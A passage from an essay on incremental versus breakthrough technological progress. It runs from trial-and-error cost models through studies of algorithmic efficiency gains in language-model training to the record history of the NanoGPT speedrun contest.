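The cost falls as a power of the number of trials, which is Wright's formula with trials in place of aeroplanes. If γ is 3, each doubling of trials reduces the cost to 79 per cent of its previous level, almost exactly the aircraft industry's "Eighty Per Cent Curve". This happens although no worker in the model learns anything and the trials do not become better aimed.

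The regularity also holds only on average. The first trial is always the best so far, the second has a one-in-two chance of beating it, the third a one-in-three chance of being the best, and so on. Over 99 trials these chances add up to 5.2, so a single factory would see its cost drop about five times in irregular jumps and stay the same for the other 94 trials. Adding together many such steps or factories produces a smooth curve.

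The lead changed well over a hundred times in an average programming contest. If every entry had been a new program drawn at random, as this version of the model assumes, a contest of 2,500 entries would have produced about eight changes of leader. Entrants did much better because they kept most of the leading program and changed a few lines, so a realistic model has to divide the design into parts.

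### Parts that depend on one another

McNerney and colleagues did this by simplifying an earlier model by the economist Philip Auerswald and others. A technology has a number of parts, each with its own cost. Changing one part also changes the costs of others that depend on it, as a smaller pump may need different pipes and a different motor. If d is the number of parts that change together, including the one the engineer meant to change, each trial works as follows:

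1. Choose a part at random.
2. Draw new random costs for that part and for the others that depend on it.
3. Keep the changes if the total cost of those parts has fallen. Otherwise go back to the old ones.

Suppose that each part now costs £10 and that each trial gives it a random new cost between £0 and £100. If a part affects only itself, one trial in ten improves it. If two parts change together, their new costs must add up to less than £20, and the chance of that is one in 50 (a triangle with an area of 20 × 20 ÷ 2 in a square of 100 × 100). With three parts the chance is about one in 220.

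McNerney and colleagues showed that in the long run the cost is proportional to the number of trials raised to the power −1/(γd). The table shows the case where γ is 1.

| Parts that change together (d) | Chance that a trial helps, when each part costs £10 | Cost after each doubling of trials | Trials needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 50% | 2 times as many |
| 2 | 1 in 50 | 71% | 4 times as many |
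| 3 | 1 in 220 | 79% | 8 times as many |
| 4 | 1 in 940 | 84% | 16 times as many |

The total number of parts does not affect the long-run rate of improvement. A machine with a thousand parts that engineers can change separately will improve more with each doubling of trials than one with ten parts that all depend on one another.

In most real designs some parts have more connections than others, so the hardest part to improve becomes a bottleneck and eventually makes up most of the cost. With a single bottleneck, the total cost stays almost level for long periods, then drops sharply when a trial happens to improve that part. With several equally difficult parts, the drops average out and progress looks steady. In the model, the sharp drops come from the same blind trial and error as the smallest savings, though a historian might credit them to a great inventor.

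The theory is hard to test because the slope of an experience curve gives only the product of γ and d. An 80 per cent curve could equally come from a design whose parts change in threes and are fairly easy to improve, or from one whose parts are independent but hard to improve. McNerney and colleagues suggest comparing engineers' diagrams of which parts affect which with the cost histories of the same products, but say γ is difficult to measure separately. They also say the trials could represent production, research or investment, so the model cannot show whether the improvements in Wright's factories came from the workers or from a laboratory.

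### What the models leave out

The engineers in these models don't learn from failed trials or use science to rule out hopeless changes. McNerney and colleagues say that an intelligent designer should do better, and *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) objects that none of these models includes the exchange between science and technology.

A more serious omission is a change of design. The parts and the connections between them never change. In Muth's model the set of possible methods is fixed too, so cost reduction eventually stops. Watt's separate condenser was a change of design. In Newcomen's engine, keeping the cylinder hotter made the steam harder to condense, and the separate condenser broke that connection. In the model's terms, Watt reduced d, which no number of trials on Newcomen's layout could have done.

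Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, had already allowed the range of possibilities to change. In their model, applied research searches a given range of results, as in Muth's, and basic research shifts the range. If the effort put into both stays constant, the long-run pace of technical change depends on how fast basic knowledge advances, and the amount of applied research determines only how far practice lags behind. On this view, multiplying Ellul's thousands of improvers tenfold would narrow the gap but not permanently speed up progress.

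The small steps may still be necessary for the large ones. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* describes a simulation by Brian Arthur and Wolfgang Polak in which logic gates, the basic elements of computer circuits, combine into larger circuits. The simulation could not reach complex designs without first finding designs of intermediate complexity. This demonstrates, in a very simple world, Ellul's claim that accumulated details make the leap possible. But Arthur and Polak had specified the goals the circuits evolved towards.

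In both the contests and the wheel experiment, someone other than the participants also set the goal. MathWorks gave solution quality and program speed more weight than code simplicity. If it had reversed the weights, the same entrants making the same small changes would have discarded some of the improvements they kept.

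## Language-model training since 2012: many tricks or one architecture

In the programming contests, everyone worked towards one score and could see what the others had changed. Research on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is similar but on a much larger scale. Since 2012, researchers in universities and companies have published many changes to how they train these models, and they judge most of the changes by a single number. They disagree about whether the gains came from many tricks or mostly from one new design, the Transformer.

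### How training works

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, which it calculates using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs the model over a large body of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable.

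The loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, averaged over a test text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 in 200 would have a loss of 5.3, and at 1 in 20 the loss would be 3.0. No model can reach zero, because writing is never completely predictable.

Researchers count the cost of training in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. A common approximation is:

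computation = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs. A bigger model or more text lowers the loss but takes more computation. A better method reaches the same loss with less computation, and the factor by which it cuts computation is its compute-equivalent gain.

In 2012 the leading neural language models were plain recurrent networks, and by about 2016 a more elaborate type called the LSTM (long short-term memory) had become standard. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory after each. Every update needs the result of the one before, so the computer cannot process a whole passage at once. A Transformer compares each token directly with the earlier ones, without a running memory. It gives each earlier token a weight and uses the weighted average, an operation called attention.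 In "the engine stopped because its valve stuck", it can give "engine" a high weight when it processes "its". Graphics chips can make all these comparisons at the same time.

### The estimate to be explained

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula in which the loss falls as parameters and training tokens increase, and included a yearly increase in the effect of each parameter and token. They found that the computation needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

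At that rate, the gain from 2014 to 2023 would be about 22,000-fold. The computation developers used grew about a million-fold, so on a logarithmic scale better methods contributed about 42 per cent of the combined growth. Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive. They observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold and could not separate better methods from better training text.

They also estimated that the Transformer contributed a 7.2-fold gain, with a range of 3.3 to 45.7. That is about 20 per cent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, which would leave four fifths to everything else and would support Ellul's view. But their formula gave the Transformer nearly the same advantage at every model size, 6.6-fold at 10^22 FLOPs and 7.2-fold at 10^25, although they warned that some innovations might help little at small scale and much more at large scale.

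The formula also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows what can go wrong if they do not. Leaving out the number of parameters, the formula becomes:

ln(loss) = constant − β × ln(training tokens) − b × year

rate of progress = b ÷ β

Laboratories decide how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small trials. If those with the best methods use less data because they can match their rivals without it, extra data will seem to reduce the loss less than it does. The estimate of β will then be too small and the estimated rate of progress too high. If they use more data than their rivals instead, the estimated rate will be too low.

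Experiments that kept the method fixed found a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04, so Whitfill suggests that Ho and colleagues overstated the rate by a factor of about nine. He calls this very much a first-pass estimate. It is hard to believe if taken literally, because dividing the yearly rate by nine would reduce the 22,000-fold gain to threefold, less than even the lowest estimate for the Transformer alone. His general point is sound, and he recommends experiments in which researchers choose the method and the amount of computation themselves.

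### Putting old parts back

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments of this kind in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Neil Thompson of MIT, who supervised the work, had also helped to produce the 22,000-fold estimate. The team started with a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and a modern training recipe, then changed one component back to an older version. They readjusted the learning rate, which sets how much the parameters change at each step, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. An experiment that removes or reverts one component is called an ablation.

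| Modern component | Older version | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer | After each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which sets a separate step size for each parameter | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of the order of tokens | Encoding with sine waves | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
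| Cosine schedule for the learning rate | Other schedules | under 1.05 |

No single change doubled efficiency, and the combined effect of the changes was smaller than their separate effects implied. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, compared with the 3.55-fold loss predicted from the separate results. From an LSTM to the modern Transformer, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

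They explain this by imagining a modern car with the engine of a Model T Ford. It might run worse than the Model T did, because the rest of the car does not fit that engine, so a tester would overrate the modern engine. Suppose a training recipe with two new components needs 50 units of computation, 80 if either is reverted, and 100 if both are. Reverting each component separately suggests two 1.6-fold gains, which multiply to 2.56, but the combined gain is only 2-fold. The log share assumes that gains multiply, so shares calculated from the actual ablations would add up to about 150 per cent of the gain from the LSTM to the modern Transformer.

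The share of the gain due to small improvements also depends on how it is measured. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to models of many sizes. With these figures, the four components account for about 14 per cent of the total gain in logarithms. Individual training runs gave 2.7 and 5.9, which would raise the share to 56 per cent. So at this size, the experiments do not show whether the small steps or the new architecture contributed more.

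They do show that neither contributed close to 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues added estimates from other studies for three changes they had not tested: better data sets (3-fold), better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6-fold) and mixture of experts (2-fold), which divides part of the network into blocks and uses only a few of them for each token. This brought the total to about 76-fold, leaving a 290-fold gap.

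### An advantage that grows with size

To look for the missing gain, they trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters. The loss of each type followed a curve of the form:

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the computation, 1.9 is the loss that no model can get below, and α measures how fast extra computation lowers the remaining loss. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a Transformer built roughly as in 2017 and 0.093 for the modern one. Most of the change in how models benefit from extra computation therefore came from the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, and little came from the small improvements since 2017.

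Setting the losses of the LSTM and the 2017 Transformer equal shows how much more computation the LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with C:

LSTM's computation ÷ Transformer's computation = constant × C^(0.089/0.067 − 1)

The exponent on the right is about 0.33, so the Transformer's advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in its computation. The first two rows of the table are calculated from the fitted curves, and the last is the published figure for a typical 2023 budget.

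| Transformer's computation | LSTM's computation for the same loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOPs | about 6 × 10^15 | 6 |
| 10^17 FLOPs | about 3 × 10^18 | 29 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs | about 1.7 × 10^25 | 1,300 |

Nobody improved the Transformer between the first row and the last. This is what researchers mean by a scale-dependent innovation.

The last row also includes a correction from 2022. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan advised putting most of any increase in computation into a larger model. Two years later, a DeepMind group led by Jordan Hoffmann found that the amount of text should grow at least as fast as the model, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate this. For 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, Kaplan's formulas give about 50 billion parameters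 and 43 billion tokens, and Hoffmann's give about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. By Hoffmann's formula for the loss, his group's split matches the result of Kaplan's with 3.7 times less computation. At 10^20 FLOPs the factor is only about 1.2, which may be why the mistake lasted until training runs had become very large.

Gundlach and colleagues put the steps together for 2023. The last column gives each step's log share.

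| Step | Factor | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's balance | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Innovations whose gain does not depend on size | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent steps make up 88 per cent of the gain, whereas in the steam engine large and small steps each contributed about half. But the rebalancing is an odd sort of great invention, because it left the design unchanged and only set a better ratio after an expensive series of trials, much as Smeaton had done with his model engine. If it counts as a refinement, the large steps' share falls to the Transformer's 72 per cent.

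The study's total has changed between versions, but the scale-dependent steps account for about nine tenths of it in all three. The first version gave 21,400-fold for 2017 to 2025, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026). Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for the ICML 2026 conference, which gives 6,930-fold for 2012 to 2023, is also out of date.

The current total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data or a long tail of other innovations could fill the gap. The gap is probably wider, because their total covers eleven years and the 22,000 figure covers only nine. Halving the computation every eight months for eleven years would reduce it more than 90,000-fold. But even if small improvements filled all of this larger gap, the two scale-dependent steps would still account for about 63 per cent of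 the gain.

### Steady growth without new inventions

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses a thought experiment to show how this could mislead a statistician. Suppose everybody switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018, then kept the same algorithms but built larger models until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage grew tenfold with size, the method behind the 22,000 would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, even though the algorithms had stayed the same.

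The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers that all use mixture of experts, which they assume gives a constant twofold gain. The series improves by about 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs, but does not improve compared with ordinary Transformers.

MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the study, says that apparent algorithmic progress may come from more computing "rather than many incremental innovations". If so, the trend is poor evidence for Ellul's view that technology grows through thousands of small improvements, much as the smooth learning curves of wartime factories were. It is also poor evidence that technology grows without anyone deciding that it should, since the Transformer's advantage grew only because companies chose to pay for larger training runs.

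### How far the result can be trusted

The experiments went up to about 10^17 FLOPs, and the budget for 2023 is about 100,000 times larger, so a small error in the exponents has a large effect. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM's exponent and the Transformer's by 25 per cent either way. The total gain ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold if the curves must still match the measurements at 10^16 FLOPs, and from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold if they need not. In every case the two scale-dependent steps contributed most of the gain.

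The results may also understate how well LSTMs can perform, because researchers have spent years learning how to train ever larger Transformers and hardly anybody has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues concede that more careful tuning might narrow the gap. They did try a two-layer LSTM, but it did worse than their one-layer version at every size.

On the other hand, their baseline probably already includes some of the early small improvements. They trained the LSTM with AdamW and GPT-2's tokeniser from 2019, neither of which existed in 2012, so the total leaves out any savings from those changes.

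Their assumption about mixture of experts may be wrong too. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, cites one estimate of a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOPs and another of a 20-fold gain at 10^20. In both estimates, the gain grows with scale. Gains this large would make mixture of experts a third large step and further reduce the share of progress that came from small ones.

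### Better data and work after training

Data quality is a more serious omission, because Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in model recipes with improvements in data. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, with the new optimisers, position encodings and normalisation that came between them. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, which draws on the whole web and uses more sophisticated filters. They found that better data mattered more, though they call it naive to conclude that most AI progress from 2019 to 2024 was data engineering.

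Others had suspected this. Beren Millidge complains in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that forecasters call all gains not explained by computing power "algorithmic progress", whatever their source. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that data quality and scale-dependent changes may explain most of the measured gains, and that earlier estimates had mostly not allowed for either. This is a considerable concession, because staff at Epoch AI, a research institute, produced much of the 22,000-fold estimate.

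Preparing data comes closer to Ellul's picture than designing an architecture does. It involves many filters and choices, and Byrnes points out that companies spend billions of dollars a year on material written by human experts. A model's users never learn these experts' names, but the companies commission the work and decide which subjects it covers. Filtering may also become less useful as computation grows. It helps when computation is scarce, according to a study cited by Forethought, but a developer with enough computation does best not to filter at all.

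The loss also doesn't reflect much of what developers do after the main training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions or to reason at length before it answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training computation. Their count of operations also omits changes that use a chip more fully without reducing that count.

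Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, estimates that all improvements to the core method since the Transformer add up to perhaps a tenfold gain, or about 30 per cent a year. As a check, he compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a small open model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train. He guesses that the 600-fold saving came from cheaper hardware (6-fold), better learning methods (5-fold), better use of the chips (2.5-fold) and better data (8-fold).

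Both models are Transformers, so the example shows how much people can achieve without changing the architecture. If the guesses are right, the improvement was about a hundredfold in seven years, excluding gains from hardware. Small steps matter much more when progress is measured by the cost of doing a set of tasks than in the reconstruction based on loss.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the gains higher still, at about fourfold a year. He says that leading companies regularly find improvements, often of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold. Seven or eight of the 1.2-fold improvements would make up a fourfold gain. Byrnes suspects double counting. If a company buys more chips, finds that it can use only 40 per cent of their capacity instead of 60, and then gets back to 60, its engineers may record a 1.5-fold improvement, while an outsider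 would see only a company with more chips. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the fourfold rate is of this kind without the companies' records.

Byrnes uses the history to weigh two views. The first is that people quickly get close to the best possible efficiency once they have adopted an approach. The second, which is nearer to Ellul's, is that there are a great many improvements, which take thousands of years of work to find and together multiply efficiency many times over. Byrnes thinks language models support the first view, but only if his estimates are right, and he does not consider the evidence strong.

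### The parts the Transformer was made from

Since most of the reconstructed gain comes from the Transformer, it matters how much of the Transformer was new. Attention was already three years old when the Transformer was published in 2017. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) thought that compressing each sentence into a list of numbers of fixed length made translation programs worse. They let the program search the original sentence for the parts relevant to each word it was about to write. Most systems that used attention before the Transformer combined it with a recurrent network.

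Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent network and kept attention. They credit others with the shortcuts that carry numbers past each layer, the rescaling of those numbers, the optimiser, the splitting of words into smaller pieces, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Their own additions included a way of scaling the comparisons used in attention and running several attention operations side by side, known as multi-head attention.

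"Attention Is All You Need" also reported ablations, using a standard score for translation quality. The basic model's score fell from 25.8 to 24.9 with one attention operation instead of eight, and to 24.6 without dropout. Dropout, an existing technique, therefore added more to the score than multi-head attention, which the paper introduced. On the main English-to-German test, the basic model scored 27.3, while the best earlier combination of models scored 26.36 and had used 23 times as much computation.

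The invention of the Transformer is close to Ellul's 1954 account of the inventor, except that the decisive step was to remove something, recurrence. It also resembles Watt's condenser, which removed a conflict in the older design. Recurrence had required computers to process a text in order, and no adjustment to the LSTM's other parts could change that.

"Attention Is All You Need" lists its eight contributors as equal, in random order. A footnote describes what each did. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with attention and started the work, Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models, and Noam Shazeer proposed multi-head attention. Niki Parmar tuned and tested "countless model variants", and Llion Jones, Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez built much of the code. WIRED's *Name: Noam Shazeer* (2024) reports that Shazeer was surprised to see his name first in an early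 draft, and that the group decided to "sabotage" the custom of ranking contributors. The invention therefore had several known inventors, and much of their work consisted of small adjustments.

The published improvements that followed do not look like the work of interchangeable people either. Shazeer, who contributed to the largest step, also contributed to several of the small ones. He was the first-named researcher on an influential mixture-of-experts design in 2017 and proposed a memory-saving form of attention in 2019. In 2020 he proposed the SwiGLU function, which gave a 1.17-fold improvement in the ablations.

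Others might still have invented the Transformer soon afterwards. Vaswani and colleagues name three earlier designs that were also meant to reduce step-by-step processing, each using a sliding window over nearby words, so other researchers were already working on the problem. Forethought argues that as computing budgets grow, even a badly built Transformer would beat a well-tuned LSTM, perhaps by 100-fold instead of 1,000-fold, so somebody would have noticed before long. This argument is convincing about the long run, but it assumes budgets would have kept growing. Companies might have been slower to pay for huge training runs if their best model had been an LSTM.

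## The NanoGPT speedrun: a public contest in faster training

Since Vaswani and colleagues published the Transformer in 2017, researchers have made many small changes to it, mostly inside companies that keep the details private. The NanoGPT speedrun is an exception, a public contest to train one small Transformer as fast as possible. Its participants have published the code behind every record since May 2024. The model stays about the same size, so nobody can win by scaling up, which is how the Transformer gained most of its advantage over the LSTM. The contest therefore shows how far people can get by refining a design that already works.

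### The rules and the record times

In May 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a copy of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Keller Jordan, another researcher, invited anyone to reach the same loss, 3.28, faster on the same hardware. At that loss, the model typically gives the right next token a probability of about 1 in 27.

Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, lists only a few rules. Contestants may change almost anything except the training and test text. Because two runs of the same code end with slightly different losses, a contestant has to repeat the run and show that the average loss is at most 3.28, with less than a 1 per cent chance that luck explains the result.

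Even in a volunteer contest, someone has to decide which improvements count. In January 2025 one contestant reached the target in 2.77 minutes, faster than any record at the time, by splitting the text into tokens differently. Jordan found the result very interesting but did not accept it as a record, because the rules don't allow changes to the tokens. He also banned a software setting that saved about 3 seconds of timed training but added about 25 minutes of untimed preparation.

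| Date | Record time | Speed compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | 1.8 times |
| January 2025 | 2.93 minutes | 15 times |
| October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 19 times |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 31 times |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds | 33 times |
| June 2026 | about 77.5 seconds | 35 times |

The last row is the work of Recursive, a company building an automated research system. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* gives its time as 77.5 seconds, and a post by Wang (2026) gives 77.34. Both give the previous record as 79.7 seconds.

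Most of the early gain came from learning as much from less text. Karpathy's model was trained on 10 billion tokens to reach the target, and by early 2025 the fastest model needed 0.73 billion. Training was 15 times faster with nearly 14 times less text, so training time per token had fallen by only about a tenth.

### Five steps and fifteen

Jordan's table lists the time, date and contributors for each of the first 21 records. From the times, we can calculate each of the 20 steps' share of the total log speedup from Karpathy's 45 minutes to the 2.93 minutes of January 2025.

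| Step | Main changes | Minutes before and after | Factor | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record 5 | Four changes to the design of the network | 22.3 to 15.2 | 1.47 | 14% |
| Record 2 | Better learning rate, rotary encoding of token order | 45 to 31.4 | 1.43 | 13% |
| Record 12 | Switch to FlexAttention, new software for attention | 7.2 to 5.03 | 1.43 | 13% |
| Record 9 | New shortcuts between layers, two changes to training | 10.8 to 8.2 | 1.32 | 10% |
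| Record 3 | The Muon optimiser | 31.4 to 24.9 | 1.26 | 8% |
| The other fifteen | | | 3.07 | 41% |

The five largest steps account for about 59 per cent of the gain (the rounded shares add up to slightly less), which is close to the split between large and small steps in the steam engine. But several of these steps combine multiple changes. Record 5 combined four changes by two people. If the four contributed equally, each accounts for only 3.5 per cent, and what looked like one new design would count as four minor adjustments. Only records 3 and 12 consist of a single main change, and together they make up 22 per cent of the gain.

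Progress then slowed. The first 20 steps cut the training time by an average of 13 per cent each, and the next 56, up to March 2026, by an average of 1.3 per cent each. The record stayed around three minutes for the first half of 2025, and some observers thought the contest was finished.

### Ideas from outside

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, classified all 77 records that 36 contributors had set up to March 2026 by how deep each idea was and where it came from. An idea was shallow if it took little more than using a new library or adjusting a setting, moderate if adapting it required expertise, and deep if it was novel or brought over from another field in a way that was not obvious. METR called only one record, the Muon optimiser, a breakthrough. The labels are the judgement of one METR staff member, who had help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

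Shallow and moderate ideas together produced about 21-fold of the 31-fold gain. If these factors multiply, as METR's figures for the origin of ideas do, the deep ideas and the breakthrough contributed about 1.5-fold. On a log scale, the shallow and moderate ideas then account for 89 per cent of the gain.

The gains are almost as uneven when grouped by the origin of the idea. Ideas that contestants took directly from a paper or software library gave a 6.7-fold gain, those they adapted gave 3.0-fold, and those they invented gave 1.6-fold, or 55, 32 and 14 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. Muon, the only invention among the first 20 records, gave 1.26-fold. A third of the later records, about 19, were inventions, but together they gave about 1.27-fold, or a little over 1 per cent each.

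METR's labels describe only the work done inside the contest, which weakens what at first looks like the best support for Ellul in any of the cases. To set record 12, a contestant only had to move the code to FlexAttention, which engineers working on the PyTorch software library had just released. METR points out that the library itself is sophisticated. A large step by those engineers therefore appears in the record as a shallow idea that cut the time by 30 per cent. Record 7, which saved 8 per cent, was simply an upgrade to a new version of PyTorch.

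The contest looks much faster than the field as a whole, largely because contestants imported methods that researchers elsewhere had already invented and that Karpathy's starting code did not yet include. A 31-fold gain in 22 months is a rate of about 6.5-fold a year. METR reports that Hans Gundlach and Parker Whitfill each used the contest to estimate progress since the original GPT-2 of 2019, and both found that the computation needed had fallen by a factor of only 1.6 or 1.7 a year. At 1.6 a year, seven years of progress in the field come to about 27-fold, nearly as much as the contest gained in 22 months.

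The total gain since 2019 is far less certain than the yearly rate suggests. Gundlach estimates that cost fell about 75-fold, while Whitfill estimates that training on fixed hardware became 707 times faster, partly through fuller use of the chips.

### Muon

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. The usual optimiser, AdamW, adjusts each parameter separately. Jordan and his collaborators wanted to adjust them in groups, because a Transformer stores most of its parameters in large tables, or matrices.

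After each batch of text, the computer works out how every number in a matrix should change. The proposed change is itself a matrix, G, and it usually pushes hard in a few directions and weakly in many others. Mathematicians can write any matrix as

G = U × S × Vᵀ

where U and V describe the directions and S lists how strong each one is. Muon drops S and uses approximately U × Vᵀ, so that every direction gets about the same push, including weak ones that the model would otherwise learn slowly.

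Calculating U and V exactly would take too long. Muon instead scales G down and repeats a short calculation five times, which changes each strength s as follows:

new s = 3.4445 s − 4.7750 s³ + 2.0315 s⁵

A direction with a strength of 1 goes to 0.70, then 1.11, 0.72, 1.09 and 0.70. One with a strength of 0.01 goes to 0.03, 0.12, 0.40, 1.09 and 0.70, so the hundredfold difference between them disappears. The results never settle exactly at 1, but Jordan found that this mattered little, so he chose the three numbers to raise weak directions as quickly as possible.

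METR classes Muon as invented in the speedrun, but Jordan's group had worked out many of the details in an earlier contest on image recognition. They got the idea for the repeated calculation from a draft paper that Jeremy Bernstein, one of its two authors, had sent them. The draft proposed the calculation, a variant of one that Günther Schulz published in 1933, as a faster way to run Shampoo, an optimiser from 2018. This history fits Usher's idea of cumulative synthesis, including the circumstances that set the stage. If Bernstein had not sent the draft, Jordan's group might have kept to an exact calculation, which Jordan says would have been too slow to be useful.

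Muon also shows how much later refinements can add to a large step. Its introduction in October 2024 cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a 1.26-fold speedup. Within two weeks, record 4 had improved Muon and record 6 had spread its extra calculations across the eight chips. Together, these two refinements sped up training 1.30-fold, slightly more than Muon's introduction had. In 2025 a contestant replaced Muon's repeated calculation with a more accurate method from another paper, which saved about a second more.

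Unlike most of the contest's ideas, Muon has spread beyond it, to the training of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two very large Chinese language models. Jordan's group tested Muon on a model of 124 million parameters, but it also turned out to work on models thousands of times larger.

### Six tenths of a second

Many more records are like the one that three Yale students set in the spring of 2026 for a course on AI infrastructure. One of them, who blogs as djdumpling, published an unusually full account of the work, including the failures. The record was 81.8 seconds when they began, and they cut it to 81.2.

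They tried a couple of dozen ideas from recent papers, conversations with AI models and the leaderboard of another contest. About a third failed in their first run. A new function inside the network made training collapse from every starting point they tried. Halving the width of some layers made training about 13 seconds faster but left the loss 0.04 above the target. Feeding the model shorter passages at first should have saved about 3 seconds, but the software had to be set up again each time the length changed, which took more time than the shorter passages saved.

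The idea that worked came from a paper on what its author calls exclusive self-attention. Part of what attention returns to a token is the token's own information, which a shortcut already carries past the layer. The students subtracted some of this repetition:

new output = y − tanh(α) × (y · v) × v

Here y is the output of attention, v is a vector of length 1 that represents the token's own contribution, and (y · v) measures how much of v the output contains. The function tanh keeps the strength of the correction between −1 and 1, and the model learns α during training.

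The students' first version subtracted the whole repetition in three layers, as the paper suggested, and ended just over the target in every run. Letting each attention operation learn its own α lowered the loss a little. The learned values ranged from 0.77 to 0.96 in one layer and from 0.08 to 0.56 in another. The students then removed the correction from the layer with the smallest values, expecting to save time, but this did not help. Extending the correction to all six suitable layers did help, and it required only 36 more parameters and changes to about 15 lines of code.

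The lower loss let them cut the training schedule from 1,440 steps to 1,410. They tested three versions ten times each on a similar machine with newer chips.

| Version | Average time | Average loss | Meets the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous record, 1,440 steps | 80.40 s | 3.27941 | Yes |
| Same code, 1,410 steps | 78.76 s | 3.28316 | No |
| With the correction, 1,410 steps | 79.85 s | 3.27865 | Yes |

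Cutting 30 steps saved 1.64 seconds, but the extra calculations added 1.09 seconds, for a net saving of 0.55 seconds. The time varied by only 0.1 or 0.2 seconds between runs, so ten runs are enough to show that the saving is real.

The students report a probability of 0.0014 that luck produced their lower loss, and describe it as a comparison with the previous record. But their averages and spreads give a probability of about 0.2 for that comparison. The same figures give 0.0014 for the test the rules require, which is whether the average loss is below 3.28. The record is valid, since the rules do not require a lower loss than the last one, but it is weak evidence that the correction improved the model beyond making up for the missing steps.

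The new record improved on the old one by 0.7 per cent, which is about 0.2 per cent of the contest's total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. It would take about 94 improvements of that size to halve the training time.

The students concluded that the record code was a tight local optimum. A replacement had to beat a part that skilled people had adjusted for months, while an addition only had to improve the code as it stood. Miu and colleagues had described the same problem in the MathWorks contests.

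### How much carries over to larger models

A contest judged by one number on one small model will also reward tricks that work nowhere else. Jordan agrees that some of the methods probably won't work on larger models, particularly those that add structure to the network, such as a cap on how extreme its predictions can be. Record 18 came from lowering that cap from 30 to 15.

He also tested the objection by enlarging the model in the code of 18 October 2024 to 1.5 billion parameters, the size of the biggest GPT-2. It matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible ending for a passage, and cost $233 to train, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. The small model of that date trained 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as Karpathy's original, so the larger one kept roughly 70 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. That is encouraging for a model 12 times the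 size. But the largest commercial models are hundreds of times bigger again, and a contest with a fixed model size cannot identify methods whose advantage grows with scale, which Gundlach and colleagues found to be the most valuable.

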